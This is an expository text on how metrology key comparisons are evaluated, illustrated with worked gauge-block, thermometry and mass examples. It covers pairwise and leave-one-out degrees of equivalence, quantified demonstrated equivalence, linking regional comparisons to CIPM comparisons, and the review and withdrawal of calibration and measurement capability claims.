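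Publication of pairwise degrees of equivalence was already incomplete before 2021. BIPM's *Key comparisons CCM.M-K5 and COOMET.M.M-K5* (2014), which covers mass standards from 200 mg to 2 kg, gives none for institutes that took part only in the Euro-Asian comparison.

One argument against publishing pairwise degrees of equivalence is that there are so many of them. Twenty institutes form 190 pairs, and nine or ten of these would be discrepant by chance even if every institute stated its uncertainty perfectly. A reader who looked up a single pair might mistake such a result for a real fault. Another argument is that readers can calculate the differences themselves from the published results.

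The uncertainty of the difference is harder to calculate. For A and B it is 5.7 nm, not the 4.4 nm obtained by combining their published values of U, 3.1 nm each, because both deviations contain the error of the same reference value. Combining the institutes' own uncertainties instead gives the correct figure, but only if their results are independent. In the earlier drift example, treating the corrections for months 9 and 10 as independent would add an uncertainty of 0.95 units to the difference instead of 0.07.

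*Statistical Uncertainty Analysis of Key Comparison CCEM-K2*, by Zhang, Sedransk and Jarrett, dealt with this problem in a real comparison of electrical standards. The travelling standards changed with time, and the analysis predicted their values from the pilot's measurements, which correlated the results of all the institutes. Zhang and colleagues included all the resulting covariances in the uncertainties for institutes, pairs and the reference value, and had to treat the pilot differently from the other institutes. An outsider could not easily reconstruct such uncertainties from a table of results, so the case for publishing pairwise degrees of equivalence is strongest in comparisons like this one.

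Some metrologists would rely more heavily on comparisons between pairs of institutes. Steele and Douglas (2006), in *Consistency Measures for Peer-to-Peer Comparisons*, describe a way to test consistency between pairs without a reference value. The thermometry committee's guide, available from BIPM, explains how to calculate pairwise degrees of equivalence directly from the results. This avoids choosing between 11.1 nm and 13.25 nm as the reference value, but the guide requires the calculation to include any dark uncertainty, which involves a similar choice. If every institute has the 4.2 nm of dark uncertainty estimated for the gauge block, the expanded uncertainty of the difference between A and E grows from 5.7 to 13.1 nm, which is more than the 10 nm by which they differ.

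### Leaving an institute out of its own reference value

A's deviation of −1.1 nm is partly a comparison of A with itself, because A's result contributes to the reference value. A leave-one-out degree of equivalence avoids this by comparing each institute with a reference value calculated from the others. The weighted mean of B, C and D is 11.83 nm, with a standard uncertainty of 1.63 nm. A's deviation from this mean is −1.83 nm. Because A does not contribute to the mean, the variances add to give U = 5.2 nm.

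Both numbers are larger, but A's standing is the same. The full reference value is a mixture of A's result and the mean of the others, y = 0.4x_A + 0.6y₋A, so

d_A = x_A − y = 0.6(x_A − y₋A)

The ordinary deviation is always 0.6 times the leave-one-out deviation, and their uncertainties are in the same ratio, so d/u(d) is −0.71 either way. For a weighted mean of independent results, leaving an institute out cannot change whether its result is consistent with the reference value.

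Leaving an institute out of the reference value it is compared with can change the impression that the published figures give. In the earlier example, A claimed an uncertainty of 0.5 nm and had 91 % of the weight in the reference value from the four institutes. Its degree of equivalence would be −0.16 nm with U = 0.29 nm, which looks like excellent agreement. Compared with the other three, A's deviation is −1.83 nm with U = 3.4 nm. The leave-one-out figures show that the comparison can test A only as well as the other institutes can measure.

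With a random-effects mean, the verdict on laboratory E can depend on whether the pilot laboratory includes E's result in the mean. That result creates the dark uncertainty that makes E look consistent, so if the pilot leaves it out, the dark uncertainty disappears and E is discrepant.

Possolo and his task group thought leave-one-out values were probably more realistic. They also noted that institutes excluded from the reference value already get such values. E's 8.9 nm in the first table is an example, so one table can contain both leave-one-out and ordinary values. But the group recommended leave-one-out values only as a check on the reference value, because they have larger uncertainties and complicate the link to regional comparisons.

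Milton and Cox (2003), in *Evaluating degrees of equivalence using 'exclusive' statistics*, likewise found some benefit for single institutes but considered the approach unsuitable for pairs. In the gauge block example, A's leave-one-out deviation is −1.83 nm and B's is +1.50 nm, a gap of 3.33 nm, although their results differ by only 2 nm. Subtracting the deviations does not give the difference between the institutes because the two have different baselines. For most comparisons, it seems right to adopt the task group's compromise of publishing the ordinary values on a common baseline and reporting the leave-one-out values where one institute dominates or the model includes dark uncertainty.

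### A lasting bias or a single occasion

The 1999 arrangement describes the degree of equivalence as a property of a measurement standard, which an institute keeps for years, but the pilot calculates it from one set of measurements of one travelling standard. The number alone does not show whether a deviation will recur. If PTB's barometer reads low, its deviation will recur in every calibration until someone repairs the barometer. If a technician left a speck of dust under the gauge block, the deviation is a poor guide to the institute's next measurement.

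CIPM's rules lean towards treating a degree of equivalence as a lasting description of an institute's standard. Under the 2021 guidelines, each institute has only one listed degree of equivalence per measurand, and an institute that links a regional comparison to the worldwide one keeps its original value. These rules make less sense if the value records a single comparison, since a second comparison would then deserve its own entry.

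Chunovkina and Cox (2003), in *A Model-Based Approach to Key Comparison Data Evaluation*, make the lasting interpretation explicit. They borrow a model from ISO 5725, the international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods:

xᵢ = a + mᵢ + εᵢ

Here a is the value of the measurand, mᵢ is the institute's systematic bias and εᵢ is its random error. The reference value is the simple mean, which estimates a plus the average bias of the group. An institute's degree of equivalence estimates how far its bias is from that average. The uncertainty of this estimate includes only random scatter, which each institute can determine from its repeated measurements.

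Suppose 0.5 nm of the stated uncertainty of each of A, B, C and D is random. Their simple mean is 11.25 nm, and A's deviation is −1.25 nm with U = 0.87 nm, so A would probably be below the group's average again if it repeated the measurement. The conventional calculation gives −1.1 nm with U = 3.1 nm, which shows no inconsistency. Both results are correct, since A can have a real, repeatable bias that is well within the uncertainty it claims. Chunovkina and Cox check the claimed uncertainties separately, by comparing pairs of results with their full stated uncertainties.

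Their method needs no estimate of how far the institutes' systematic errors are correlated, which is often the hardest thing to determine. They recommend it especially for preliminary comparisons, when participants have not yet agreed on an uncertainty budget. But it requires each institute to have measured its scatter over a long enough period.

### Laboratory-effects models

The random-effects model in the previous section treats λᵢ, the error not covered by institute i's uncertainty budget, as extra scatter. A laboratory-effects model also estimates λᵢ for each institute, where it is called the laboratory effect. BIPM's *Guidelines for the evaluation of CMC claims in light of comparison results* (2023), written for photometry, accept either an estimate of this effect or the simple difference between the institute's result and the reference value as the degree of equivalence.

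The choice matters for E. Its result is 6.75 nm above the random-effects mean, and this gap includes both the laboratory effect λ and ε, the error that the budget covers. The model divides the gap in proportion to their variances, which are 17.6 nm² for the dark uncertainty and 4 nm² for E's own uncertainty, so 81 % of it, or 5.5 nm, goes to the laboratory effect. If the dark uncertainty is taken as known, the expanded uncertainty of this estimate is about 5.1 nm.

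The interval for E's laboratory effect therefore just excludes zero, whereas the interval for its simple deviation, with U of about 8 nm, includes it. The laboratory effect tests whether E overlooked an error, and E probably did. Its result is still not unusual for a group of institutes that all overlook errors of around 4 nm, which is what the simple deviation tests.

This conclusion depends on the rough estimate of 4.2 nm for the dark uncertainty. At 1.3 nm, the low end of the plausible range, E's laboratory effect would be 1.9 nm with U = 2.3 nm. A report that uses a laboratory-effects model should therefore state how sensitive its degrees of equivalence are to the dark uncertainty.

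### Passing because the uncertainty is large

As in the earlier case of PTB's barometer, a large claimed uncertainty can hide an error. If E had claimed a standard uncertainty of 5 nm instead of 2 nm, all five results would have passed the chi-squared test. E's deviation would have been 8.4 nm with U = 9.7 nm, so E would have appeared to agree.

Decker, Lewis and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluating Results of International Comparisons*, give real results with the same pattern. In CCL-K2, a comparison of long gauge blocks, twelve institutes measured a 175 mm block. Ten results formed the largest consistent subset, with a reference value of 145.4 nm above nominal. Germany's PTB claimed the smallest uncertainty, 13 nm, and found 122 nm. South Africa's CSIR claimed 110 nm and found 180 nm. From these figures, PTB's deviation is −23.4 nm with U = 22.5 nm, so PTB is just outside the limit. CSIR deviates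 by 34.6 nm, but its U is about 220 nm and it passes easily. (The participants also allowed for wear of the block when they compared results with the reference value, which would make the intervals wider.)

CSIR claimed only modest accuracy and achieved it, but the word "equivalence" could still mislead a reader into thinking that its measurement was as accurate as PTB's.

A large U is harder to justify when it comes from the travelling standard. If changes during transport add an independent 5 nm to every institute's uncertainty for the gauge block, the weighted mean of all five results becomes 13.2 nm. E then passes, with a deviation of 6.8 nm and U = 9.5 nm, because the block was unstable.

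Frahm and Wright (2022), in *Evaluating Inter-laboratory Comparison Data*, found this problem in published comparisons of flow, temperature and pressure. Metrologists often use the normalised error, Eₙ = d/U, and accept a result if it is between −1 and 1. In one comparison of flow meters, the travelling turbine meter drifted by up to 0.23 % between 2009 and 2012, yet two laboratories that claimed uncertainties of 0.03 % or better passed comfortably. In another, swirl in the incoming flow disturbed the turbine meter, and again every laboratory passed. That comparison was still useful because it included a second, more stable meter.

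Frahm and Wright therefore want a third verdict, "inconclusive". They divide an institute's uncertainty into a base part, from its own reference equipment, and a comparison part, from the travelling standard and the scatter of repeated readings. If the comparison part is more than twice the base part, the result is inconclusive whatever the value of Eₙ. In the unstable block example the ratio for E is 5/2 = 2.5, so E's result would be inconclusive rather than a pass. The Zener comparison between BIPM and INRIM would also be inconclusive, with a ratio of roughly ten.

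The scatter has to count, because otherwise a laboratory could pass more easily by measuring less steadily. When Frahm and Wright doubled the scatter in one laboratory's real data, its Eₙ improved from 1.03 to 0.79, but the ratio rose from 1.20 to 2.27, which made the result inconclusive.

They also calculate how much of the reference value's probability distribution lies within the institute's 95 % interval, using only the base uncertainty. If the share is below 35 %, the result is inconclusive. For E with the unstable block, it is about 13 %. The limits of 2 and 35 % are conventions, but they stop a poor travelling standard from validating everyone's claims.

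### Quantified demonstrated equivalence

Steele, Wood and Douglas of Canada's national institute replace the pass-or-fail verdict with a distance. Steele, Wood and Douglas, in *Confidence levels and confidence intervals for key comparisons to facilitate MRA decisions*, use a measure called quantified demonstrated equivalence (QDE). It is the smallest range, centred on zero, that contains the true difference with a stated confidence, normally 95 %. If the true difference has a Gaussian distribution centred on the measured difference d, with standard deviation u, the QDE is the value Q for which

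Φ((Q − d)/u) − Φ((−Q − d)/u) = 0.95

where Φ is the cumulative Gaussian distribution. When d is zero, Q is 1.96u. When d is larger than u, Q is close to |d| + 1.645u. The same distribution gives the probability that the difference is within any tolerance a user chooses, such as 5 nm:

| Institute | d (nm) | U (nm) | QDE (nm) | Probability of being within 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.1 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 99 % |
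| B | 0.9 | 3.1 | 3.5 | over 99 % |
| C | −2.1 | 7.6 | 8.4 | 75 % |
| D | 2.9 | 7.6 | 9.2 | 69 % |
| E | 8.9 | 4.7 | 12.8 | 5 % |

D passes the usual test as easily as A, but the QDE shows that the comparison demonstrates much closer agreement for A. The QDE also removes most of the incentive to claim a large uncertainty. If E claimed 5 nm, it would pass the usual test, but its QDE would rise from 12.8 to 16.3 nm. For the CCL-K2 block, the QDE is 42 nm for PTB and 225 nm for CSIR, which puts the two institutes in a more sensible order. Claiming a larger uncertainty does more to improve the probability of agreement within a fixed tolerance. E's would rise from 5 % to 24 % with the 5 nm claim, though this is still far too low for most purposes.

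The QDE also makes non-transitivity less puzzling. It is 11.4 nm between A and D, 13.4 nm between D and E, and 14.7 nm between A and E. The yes-or-no test counts two of these similar distances as agreements and one as a disagreement.

Chunovkina and Cox proposed a related measure, a tolerance interval that contains a large fraction of the differences between two institutes' results with a given probability. They extended it to groups of institutes to describe how far apart any two members' results are likely to be.

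The QDE loses information because it is a single number. An institute with a steady bias can have the same QDE as one with noisy equipment, although the first could correct its bias and the second would need better equipment. The user also has to decide how much difference is acceptable, and a manufacturer of gauge blocks will set a different limit from a machine shop.

The length committee adopted a procedure in September 2005 that included software for such evaluations. Decker and colleagues demonstrated it on CCL-K2, using spreadsheet macros named after the QDE to produce the table of equivalence for BIPM's database. CIPM's 2021 guidelines still express degrees of equivalence as a deviation and its expanded uncertainty. Anyone can calculate the QDE from these and choose a tolerance that suits the purpose.

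## Linking regional comparisons to the worldwide one

Only CIPM comparisons produce a reference value, and for any particular quantity most institutes never take part in one, because the Consultative Committees limit the number of participants. The other institutes are linked to the reference value through regional comparisons, which are open to every member of the regional organisation and to invited institutes from elsewhere. *Intercomparison of the Realizations of the ITS-90* describes a European thermometry comparison that included six institutes that had taken part in the worldwide comparison CCT-K3 and 18 that had not.

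The 18 depended on the six to connect them to the rest of the world. A linking institute takes part in both comparisons. Its deviation from the worldwide baseline is already known, so a newcomer can work out its own by comparing itself with the linking institute. Steele, Wood and Douglas, in *General Linking Methodology with Application to CCT-K3 and EUROMET Project 280*, regard such additional comparisons as the only practical way to relate so many institutes.

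### What CIPM requires of a link

In 1999 CIPM required regional key comparisons to include joint participants and gave the linked degrees of equivalence the same status as the original ones. In the 2021 guidelines, CIPM recommends at least two linking institutes. The regional protocol should follow the CIPM comparison's protocol and state how the pilot will calculate the link.

A linking institute keeps its degree of equivalence from the CIPM comparison, whatever its result in the regional one. Steele and colleagues had argued in 2001 for letting participants replace an old result with a better one, subject to the committee's approval, because an institute that cannot improve its standing has little reason to accept the expense and risk of a second comparison. They suggested choosing the possible link with the smallest QDE (the range that contains the true difference with 95 % confidence),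 but this favours links that came out near zero by luck. CIPM's rule avoids this bias, but linking institutes then do extra work for other institutes' benefit.

### A newcomer's deviation, step by step

In the gauge block example, A deviated by −1.1 nm and B by 0.9 nm from a reference value of 11.1 nm, whose variance was 1.6 nm². Suppose A and B later join a regional comparison of a different block of the same nominal length. A finds 31 nm and B finds 34 nm. A newcomer, F, finds 38 nm with a standard uncertainty of 3 nm.

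In the worldwide comparison, laboratory A measured 1.1 nm below the reference value. If it still does, its result of 31 nm for the new block puts the reference value at 31 + 1.1 = 32.1 nm. Laboratory B measured 0.9 nm above the reference value, so on the same assumption its result of 34 nm gives 34 − 0.9 = 33.1 nm. The average is 32.6 nm, so laboratory F, which measured 38 nm, deviates by 38 − 32.6 = 5.4 nm.

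To find the uncertainty, write xₖ for a linking institute's result in the CIPM comparison, zₖ for its result in the regional one and y for the reference value. Its deviation was xₖ − y, so its estimate of the reference value for the new block is

zₖ − (xₖ − y) = y + (zₖ − xₖ)

and F's deviation is

d_F = z_F − y − average of (zₖ − xₖ)

The link uses only the difference between the linking institute's two results, so any error that was the same both times cancels, just as the pilot's constant error cancels in a drift correction. A claims a standard uncertainty of 2 nm, but only the part that changes between the two occasions affects the link.

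Suppose that A and B each repeat to 1 nm. Each difference zₖ − xₖ then has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 nm², and the average of two has a variance of 1 nm². The variances of F's result, the reference value and the link add up:

| Link | F's result (nm²) | Reference value (nm²) | Link (nm²) | U (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, each repeating to 1 nm | 9 | 1.6 | 1 | 6.8 |
| A alone, repeating to 1 nm | 9 | 1.6 | 2 | 7.1 |
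| A and B, with their full 2 nm treated as independent each time | 9 | 1.6 | 4 | 7.6 |

F's deviation of 5.4 nm is less than its U of 6.8 nm, so F is consistent with the reference value. If F had taken part in the CIPM comparison without contributing to the reference value, U would have been 6.5 nm, so the link adds only 0.3 nm. The last row gives the result if the pilot ignores the cancellation and treats all of A's and B's uncertainty as new in each comparison.

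The table leaves out some small correlations. A's and B's results contributed to the reference value, so some of their errors also cancel there. Including these correlations would reduce the three values of U to 6.6, 6.9 and 6.8 nm, and F would pass in every case.

### When the error grows with the quantity

The additive link works for an error that has the same size on both objects, but many errors are proportional to the quantity being measured. For example, a thermometer error that shifts the measured length of a 500 mm steel block by 55 nm shifts that of a 100 mm steel block by only 11 nm.

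In such cases the pilot uses a ratio. Suppose a linking institute found 10.02 units in a CIPM comparison where the reference value was 10.00, so it read 0.2 % high. On a regional sample it finds 50.10. Dividing by 1.002 gives a reference value of 50.00, while subtracting 0.02 gives 50.08. A newcomer that found 50.08 would match the reference value exactly with the additive link but be 0.16 % too high with the multiplicative one. The pilot therefore needs to know whether the linking institutes' errors are constant or proportional to the measured value. CIPM allows committees to express degrees of equivalence as relative values, which suits multiplicative links.

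Radioactivity comparisons routinely use ratios. Thomas's *The BIPM key comparison database (KCDB)* gives the example of yttrium-88, which loses half its activity in about 107 days, so institutes cannot share one sample for years. Each institute measures its own sample and sends it to BIPM, which uses stable ionisation chambers and radium sources to convert the activity to a comparable "equivalent activity". The reference value for yttrium-88 was 6,893 kBq, with a standard uncertainty of 5 kBq.

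Japan's institute, NMIJ, filled many ampoules with one solution for an Asia-Pacific comparison, distributed them to the participants and sent one to BIPM. The conversion factor for that ampoule applied to every participant's result. This link is stronger than the one between the gauge blocks because BIPM measured the regional material itself. The factor depends on BIPM's reading of the ampoule, so a mistake by NMIJ in measuring the activity would not have affected the other participants' results.

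### Solving for everything at once

With several linking institutes and several objects, the pilot can treat the link as one large fitting problem. BIPM's *Linking EUROMET.M.M-K1 and CCM.M−K1* (2007) does this for one-kilogram steel weights. Ten European institutes each measured two weights, and three of them (PTB, INRIM and NPL) had taken part in the worldwide comparison. The model is simple:

result of institute i for weight k = mass of weight k + bias of institute i

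The 20 results from Europe and three known deviations from the worldwide comparison make 23 data for 12 unknowns (ten biases and two masses). Generalised least squares finds the values that best fit all the data, giving less weight to more uncertain results and allowing for errors that results have in common. Nobody had reported how strongly the errors were correlated. After discussions between NPL and BIPM metrologists, the calculation used a correlation coefficient of 0.8 for two results from the same institute and 0.4 for results from different institutes, which share such things as traceability to BIPM and the formula for air density.

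All ten institutes were consistent with the reference value. Finland's MIKES had the largest deviation, −30 µg with U = 34 µg. The chi-squared total was about 11, as expected for 11 degrees of freedom. But the fit also changed the deviations of two linking institutes, INRIM's from 0 to 12 µg and PTB's from −1 to −6 µg, while NPL's stayed at 2 µg. Under the 2021 guidelines, the linking institutes would keep their original values.

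Cox and Shirono (2023), in *Analysis of a regional metrology organization key comparison*, keep the reference value fixed during the least-squares calculation. If the linking institute claims the same uncertainty in both comparisons, and its errors in the two have a correlation coefficient ρ, their method subtracts only the fraction ρ of the institute's earlier deviation. The result is the ordinary additive link when ρ = 1. If ρ = 0, the earlier deviation gives no information about the institute's error in the new comparison, so the method ignores it.

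Cox and Shirono give an invented example in which the only linking institute had been 0.65 above the reference value, with U = 0.69, and a newcomer then read 1.9 above the linking institute. The conventional link, which subtracts the linking institute's whole deviation, puts the newcomer at 2.6 with U = 2.3, so it fails. With ρ = 0, Cox and Shirono's method puts it at 1.9 with U = 2.2, so it passes. The two methods give different verdicts for any ρ up to about 0.4.

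This is the earlier disagreement about whether a degree of equivalence describes a lasting bias or a single occasion. Cox and Shirono leave the choice of method to the committee. Their own method seems better in principle, because it uses evidence about the linking institute to estimate how much of its bias persists, whereas the conventional link always assumes that all of it does. But their method needs a reliable value of ρ, and they found that comparison reports often give no information about it. For many links, the choice will make little difference. In the gauge block example, three quarters of A's and B's variance persists, so ρ = 0.75, and F's deviation is still 5.4 nm because A's and B's earlier deviations nearly cancel. Cox and Shirono also applied three methods to part of the data from an Asia-Pacific comparison of 20-litre volumes, where ρ was 0.8. The methods gave corrections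 of 12.700, 12.701 and 12.704 ml to add to each regional result, with a standard uncertainty of about 0.11 ml.

*Linking CIPM and RMO Comparisons* (Bodnar and Possolo, 2025) compares a simple link, a weighted least-squares link and a Bayesian model on the mass comparison CCM.M-K7. The Bayesian model gave the smallest uncertainties and the deviations closest to zero, and it can allow for dark uncertainty in either comparison. A model can produce deviations close to zero by attributing part of each institute's deviation to chance, so small deviations alone are not evidence of a better link.

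### What breaks a link

Suppose that B replaces its laser after the CIPM comparison and now reads 6 nm higher, so it finds 40 nm instead of 34 nm for the regional block. B's estimate of the reference value becomes 39.1 nm, while A's is still 32.1 nm. If both institutes repeat to 1 nm, the expanded uncertainty of the difference between these estimates is 4 nm. The 7 nm gap therefore shows that something has changed, but the pilot cannot tell at which institute. F's deviation is 5.9 nm with A's estimate and −1.1 nm with B's. If B had been the only linking institute, nobody would have noticed the problem. A third linking institute would probably show whether A or B had changed.

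Thomas mentions that Russia's VNIIM got quite different results in the worldwide and European comparisons of ethanol in air. For a European comparison of capacitance standards, the organisers asked the seven laboratories that had also taken part in the worldwide comparison whether the link should use their results and how well they had repeated their measurements between the two. One preferred to be left out, and the other six gave a link with an expanded uncertainty of 0.02 parts per million, which was small compared with the uncertainties of the European results. Another European comparison, of 10 V Zener standards, had a link uncertainty of 0.283 µV, larger than the 0.2 µV uncertainty of the reference value.

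Thomas notes that the statistical method behind such links can be limited to institutes whose results in the two comparisons were close to each other. This excludes institutes that have really changed, but it can also make the rest look more repeatable than they are. Averaging over a larger group also protects the link against such changes. *Final Report on EUROMET.T-K3* recommends linking through the mean of the pilot and co-pilots, which was reproducible even when one or several of them had shifted.

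The objects measured in the two comparisons can also be too different for a reliable link. A's deviation on a short gauge block may come mainly from how its staff press the block onto a plate, while its deviation on a 500 mm block may come mainly from its thermometers. The first deviation is then a poor guide to the second. Even in gas analysis, where each sample has its own reference value from weighing the gases, Thomas requires the nominal concentrations to match before the results go on one graph.

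Such changes become more likely over time, because institutes replace equipment and staff. In 1999 the CIPM asked the regions to coordinate their comparisons with the worldwide ones and to hold them at least as often. If the regional comparison comes first, it can't be linked until the worldwide results are available. *SIM.T-K9.1*, a comparison between Peru and Canada, found that Peru's thermometer calibrations differed from Canada's by 1.58 mK at the freezing point of zinc, with U = 4.6 mK. Linking Peru's results to the rest of the world had to wait for the results of CCT-K9.

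### A chain from Estonia to the reference value

A linked institute can itself serve as a link, but each extra step adds another institute's repeatability variance. If linking F had taken three steps like the one through A and B, the link variance would have been 3 nm² instead of 1 nm², and U would have been 7.4 nm.

CCT-K9 compared how institutes calibrate platinum resistance thermometers at fixed points, the temperatures at which pure substances melt, freeze or reach their triple point. BIPM's *CIPM MRA* (2018) shows seven regional comparisons, from five regions, linked to it. The European one, *EURAMET.T-K9*, consisted of five separate star comparisons, each with a CCT-K9 participant as its pilot and link. The pilots' results differed. At the zinc point, BIPM's *CCT-K9 and SIM.T-K9.3* puts the Dutch institute, VSL, 2.53 mK above the reference value and NPL 1.78 mK below it. An institute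 that matched VSL exactly would therefore differ by 4.3 mK from one that matched NPL exactly.

Estonia's institute, Metrosert, was not in any of the stars. It was compared with Norway's Justervesenet (JV), which had been in the star of the French institute LNE-Cnam. The chain therefore runs from Metrosert to JV, to LNE-Cnam and then to the reference value. Olsen and Tammik, in *Linkage for Metrosert to CCT-K9 via the EURAMET-T.K9.1 bilateral comparison*, add three terms:

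Metrosert − reference = (Metrosert − JV) + (change at JV between the comparisons) + (JV − reference)

They set the middle term to zero and published these results, all in millikelvin:

| Fixed point | JV − reference | Metrosert − JV | Metrosert − reference | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury, triple point | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 3.48 |
| Gallium, melting point | −0.30 | −0.37 | −0.67 | 1.85 |
| Tin, freezing point | 0.34 | −0.24 | 0.10 | 4.90 |
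| Zinc, freezing point | 1.19 | 0.73 | 1.92 | 6.60 |

Metrosert's results are consistent with the reference value at all four points. JV's systematic errors cancel when Metrosert's difference from JV is added to JV's difference from the reference value. For example, if impurities make JV's zinc cell 0.7 mK too cold, Metrosert appears 0.7 mK too warm relative to JV, and JV appears 0.7 mK too cold relative to the reference value. Olsen and Tammik include this effect as a negative covariance, equal in magnitude to the variance of JV's systematic errors.

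The published uncertainties are larger than those calculated from the paper's own formula and listed figures. For gallium, the formula gives U = 1.5 mK, but the published value is 1.85 mK. The paper does not explain the difference, which does not affect the verdicts.

The middle term is the least well supported. JV's staff changed between the two comparisons, and JV used two tin cells and two zinc cells in the first but only one of each in the second. Olsen and Tammik argue that the procedures stayed the same, that the new staff were carefully trained, and that the observed changes of 0.43 mK for tin and 0.13 mK for zinc were smaller than JV's random uncertainty. This justifies a correction of zero, but an uncertainty of zero is optimistic. Adding JV's whole random uncertainty once more would raise U from 6.60 to 7.03 mK for zinc and from 1.85 to 2.00 mK for gallium, so the assumption makes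 little difference here.

The delay was more serious. JV and Metrosert finished measuring in 2017 and published their comparison in 2020. Olsen and Tammik could not calculate the link until the CCT-K9 report appeared in early 2023 and the European one in autumn 2024. Metrosert had by then waited about seven years for a degree of equivalence, and it described the equipment Metrosert had in 2017.

Results linked through a regional comparison have the same status as those from the worldwide one, but they can be less accurate. Trinidad and Tobago's bureau of standards, for example, was linked to the CCT-K9 reference value through a single institute, INMETRO. BIPM lists the bureau's deviation at the zinc point as −1.2 mK with U = 11.8 mK, in the same table as NIST's 0.02 mK with U = 0.61 mK.

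In the length committee's scheme, published by BIPM, comparisons in different regions link directly to one another, without a worldwide comparison. Any two of them must have at least two competent laboratories in common. The laboratories that took part in more than one comparison form a "virtual comparison", which takes the place of the worldwide one.

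## Published capability claims and how they are withdrawn

A regulator in Brazil can judge PTB's certificate without knowing PTB's degree of equivalence, by relying on PTB's published calibration and measurement capability (CMC). BIPM's *Calibration and measurement capabilities in the context of the CIPM MRA* (2024) defines a CMC as a capability available to customers under normal conditions. The institute must follow a documented procedure, perform the calibration regularly and offer it to all customers. Some institutes can measure more accurately for a few selected customers, but these special calibrations fall outside the arrangement and their certificates cannot carry its logo.

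### One entry, part by part

Every claim in the database has a code, such as SIM-T-US-0000065H-1. SIM is the regional organisation, T stands for thermometry and US for the United States. The next eight characters identify the claim, and the final 1 is its version.

The Dutch institute, VSL, has a claim for the freezing point of zinc, and Bojkovski (2026), in *CCT WG-CMC Meeting*, gives its uncertainty as 0.9 mK. A claim of this kind has four main parts:

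| Part | VSL's claim | General rule |
|---|---|---|
| Measurand | Temperature, for calibrating a platinum resistance thermometer | One measurand per claim |
| Range | The freezing point of zinc, about 419.5 °C | A lower and an upper limit, which are equal for a single value |
| Uncertainty | 0.9 mK | Normally the expanded uncertainty at 95 % |
| Method or instrument | A fixed point, with the thermometer inside a cell of freezing zinc | Any conditions that affect the result |

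An institute can state the uncertainty as a single value, a range, a formula or a table. Users interpolate linearly within a range, so a claim of 20 nm for the shortest gauge block and 100 nm for the longest means 60 nm for a block halfway between them in length. BIPM does not accept open-ended statements such as "better than 1 mK".

The best uncertainty a customer can expect is 0.9 mK. It applies to one of the best thermometers available and excludes anything that happens in transit. If the customer's thermometer is less steady and adds 1 mK during the calibration, VSL must combine the two and report about 1.3 mK on the certificate.

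### What the institute has to show

The institute first has to show that its standard is traceable to the SI. It can realise the unit itself, or obtain a calibration from BIPM or from another institute with a suitable published claim. The rule is looser for instruments that contribute little to the uncertainty. For example, PTB could have the humidity sensor in its weighing room calibrated by an accredited commercial laboratory, meaning one that an independent body has assessed as competent for a stated list of measurements.

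The institute also needs technical evidence, ideally from comparisons, for the range and uncertainty it claims. It must monitor its results under the quality standard ISO/IEC 17025, and the chair of the region's quality committee confirms that the quality system covers the whole claim.

### Two rounds of review and a veto

A member of the institute's staff enters the claim and its evidence on the database's web platform. The technical committee of the institute's own region reviews the claim, with no deadline, and then submits it to the other regions, which have three weeks to say whether they will review it and by what date. A region that does not reply in time loses the right to review the claim.

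BIPM publishes the claim if every reviewing region accepts it. If any region asks for changes, the institute may discuss drafts with the reviewers as often as it likes but can submit only one revised version. The regions then vote, and a single negative vote prevents approval. Bojkovski describes a temperature claim whose scope did not match its uncertainty table. A reviewer pointed this out during the vote, when the institute could no longer make corrections, so the claim failed. The JCRB handles any remaining disagreements and can ask CIPM to arbitrate.

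The veto protects customers only if other regions review the claims. In the twelve months before Bojkovski's report, APMP reviewed 87 % of the claims it received and SIM 34 %. Yamazawa (2025), in *JCRB Report*, describes claims "slipping through" because no region volunteers to review them, even after an automatic three-week extension, or because none votes. In those cases only the institute's own region has examined the claim, and that review can fail too. SIM reported a case in which claims written by a former SIM chairman went to the other regions without a proper regional review.

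According to BIPM's *CCQM KCWG Report to CCQM* (2026), 90 % of APMP's chemistry claims fail the first review, often because their writers do not know what standard or documents the reviewers expect. EURAMET's members refused to examine chemistry claims from Russia and Belarus, which affected 70 claims in the 2025 cycle. The chemistry committee's working group, which requires three active reviewers for each claim, had to find additional experts.

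### How far the light shines

A comparison tests a few objects, but the institute's claim usually covers a continuous range. Suppose an institute claims an expanded uncertainty of √(20² + (0.2L)²) nm for steel gauge blocks, where L is the length in millimetres. The constant part covers effects such as pressing the block onto a plate, and the part that grows with length covers temperature. The claim is 28 nm at 100 mm and 102 nm at 500 mm. (These figures are invented.)

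If the institute does well in a comparison of blocks of 5, 50 and 100 mm, it is reasonable to accept the claim at 30 or 70 mm, where the same effects operate. The results are much weaker evidence for the claim at 500 mm, because a thermometer error of 0.02 K causes a length error of 22 nm at 100 mm, which is within the claimed uncertainty, but 110 nm at 500 mm, which is not.

The Consultative Committees decide which capability claims each comparison's results can support, and they have not settled every case. Bojkovski asks whether a comparison of the best platinum thermometers at fixed points also supports claims for calibrating ordinary platinum thermometers against a reference thermometer. Yamazawa reported that the mass committee had been asked what evidence would support claims above 50 kg and whether it had a guideline on this.

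A comparison's uncertainty can also be too large to confirm a claim, even at a point the comparison tested. NIST claims an uncertainty of 0.37 mK at the zinc point, but its deviation in CCT-K9 had U = 0.61 mK, so the comparison could easily have missed an error larger than the claimed uncertainty.

BIPM accepts other evidence in place of a comparison: publications, reports by experts who have visited the laboratory, active participation in regional projects, and anything else the Consultative Committee agrees to. This flexibility is unavoidable because no one could run a comparison for every published claim.

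The comparison results that support a claim can also become outdated. The measurements for CCT-K2, a comparison of low-temperature thermometers, ended in 2001, and Bojkovski asks whether the claims that depend on it are still valid. He proposes asking institutes whether they still have the same equipment, premises and staff. The chemistry committee's gas group archives comparisons after 15 years so that institutes cannot rely on them indefinitely. But the database still held 1,492 chemistry claims from before 2015.

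### When a result contradicts a claim

Suppose PTB claims an uncertainty of 0.030 mg for one-kilogram weights, and the key comparison shows that its value is 0.050 mg too low because of a faulty barometer. Once the committee has approved Draft B, PTB has to inform EURAMET's technical committee and the chair of its quality committee. If the pilot or another participant notices the discrepancy first, the pilot writes to PTB and copies the same people. Under CIPM's 2021 guidelines, EURAMET has ninety days to send the Consultative Committee and the JCRB a plan to correct the problem.

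PTB can choose among four responses:

| Response | What PTB does | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the uncertainty | Raises its claim to about 0.05 mg | The chair of the regional technical committee checks that the increase is sufficient |
| Remove the cause | Repairs the barometer and shows within six months that this solved the problem | The claim stays at 0.030 mg |
| Grey out the claim | Withdraws it temporarily, for up to five years | PTB can ask for reinstatement once it has evidence that the cause is gone |
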